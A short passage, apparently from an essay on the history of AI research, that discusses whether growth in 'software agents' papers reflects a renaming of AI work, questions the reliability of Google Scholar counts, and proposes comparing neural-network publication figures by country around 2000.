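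However, some of the growth may reflect a change of name. Ora Lassila, one of the three people who proposed the Semantic Web in 2001, has suggested that researchers used terms such as "software agents" because "artificial intelligence" had a bad reputation. The web also created far more uses for software agents, which would have attracted researchers regardless of what happened to expert systems.

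The academic counts are rough, too. Google Scholar includes duplicates and papers that mention a phrase only in passing. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen also give yearly figures, which peak at about 5,230 around 2005 and then decline slightly. Five years near that level would total about 25,000 results, not 16,700. Such errors are too small to explain the rise in the 1990s, but the small changes after 2000 mean little.

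Skepticism is also more likely to have delayed work on neural networks than on software agents. A better test would therefore use yearly counts of neural network papers by country, adjusted for the growth of computer science. These could show whether researchers in China or South Korea kept working on neural networks around 2000, when most researchers elsewhere gave them up.
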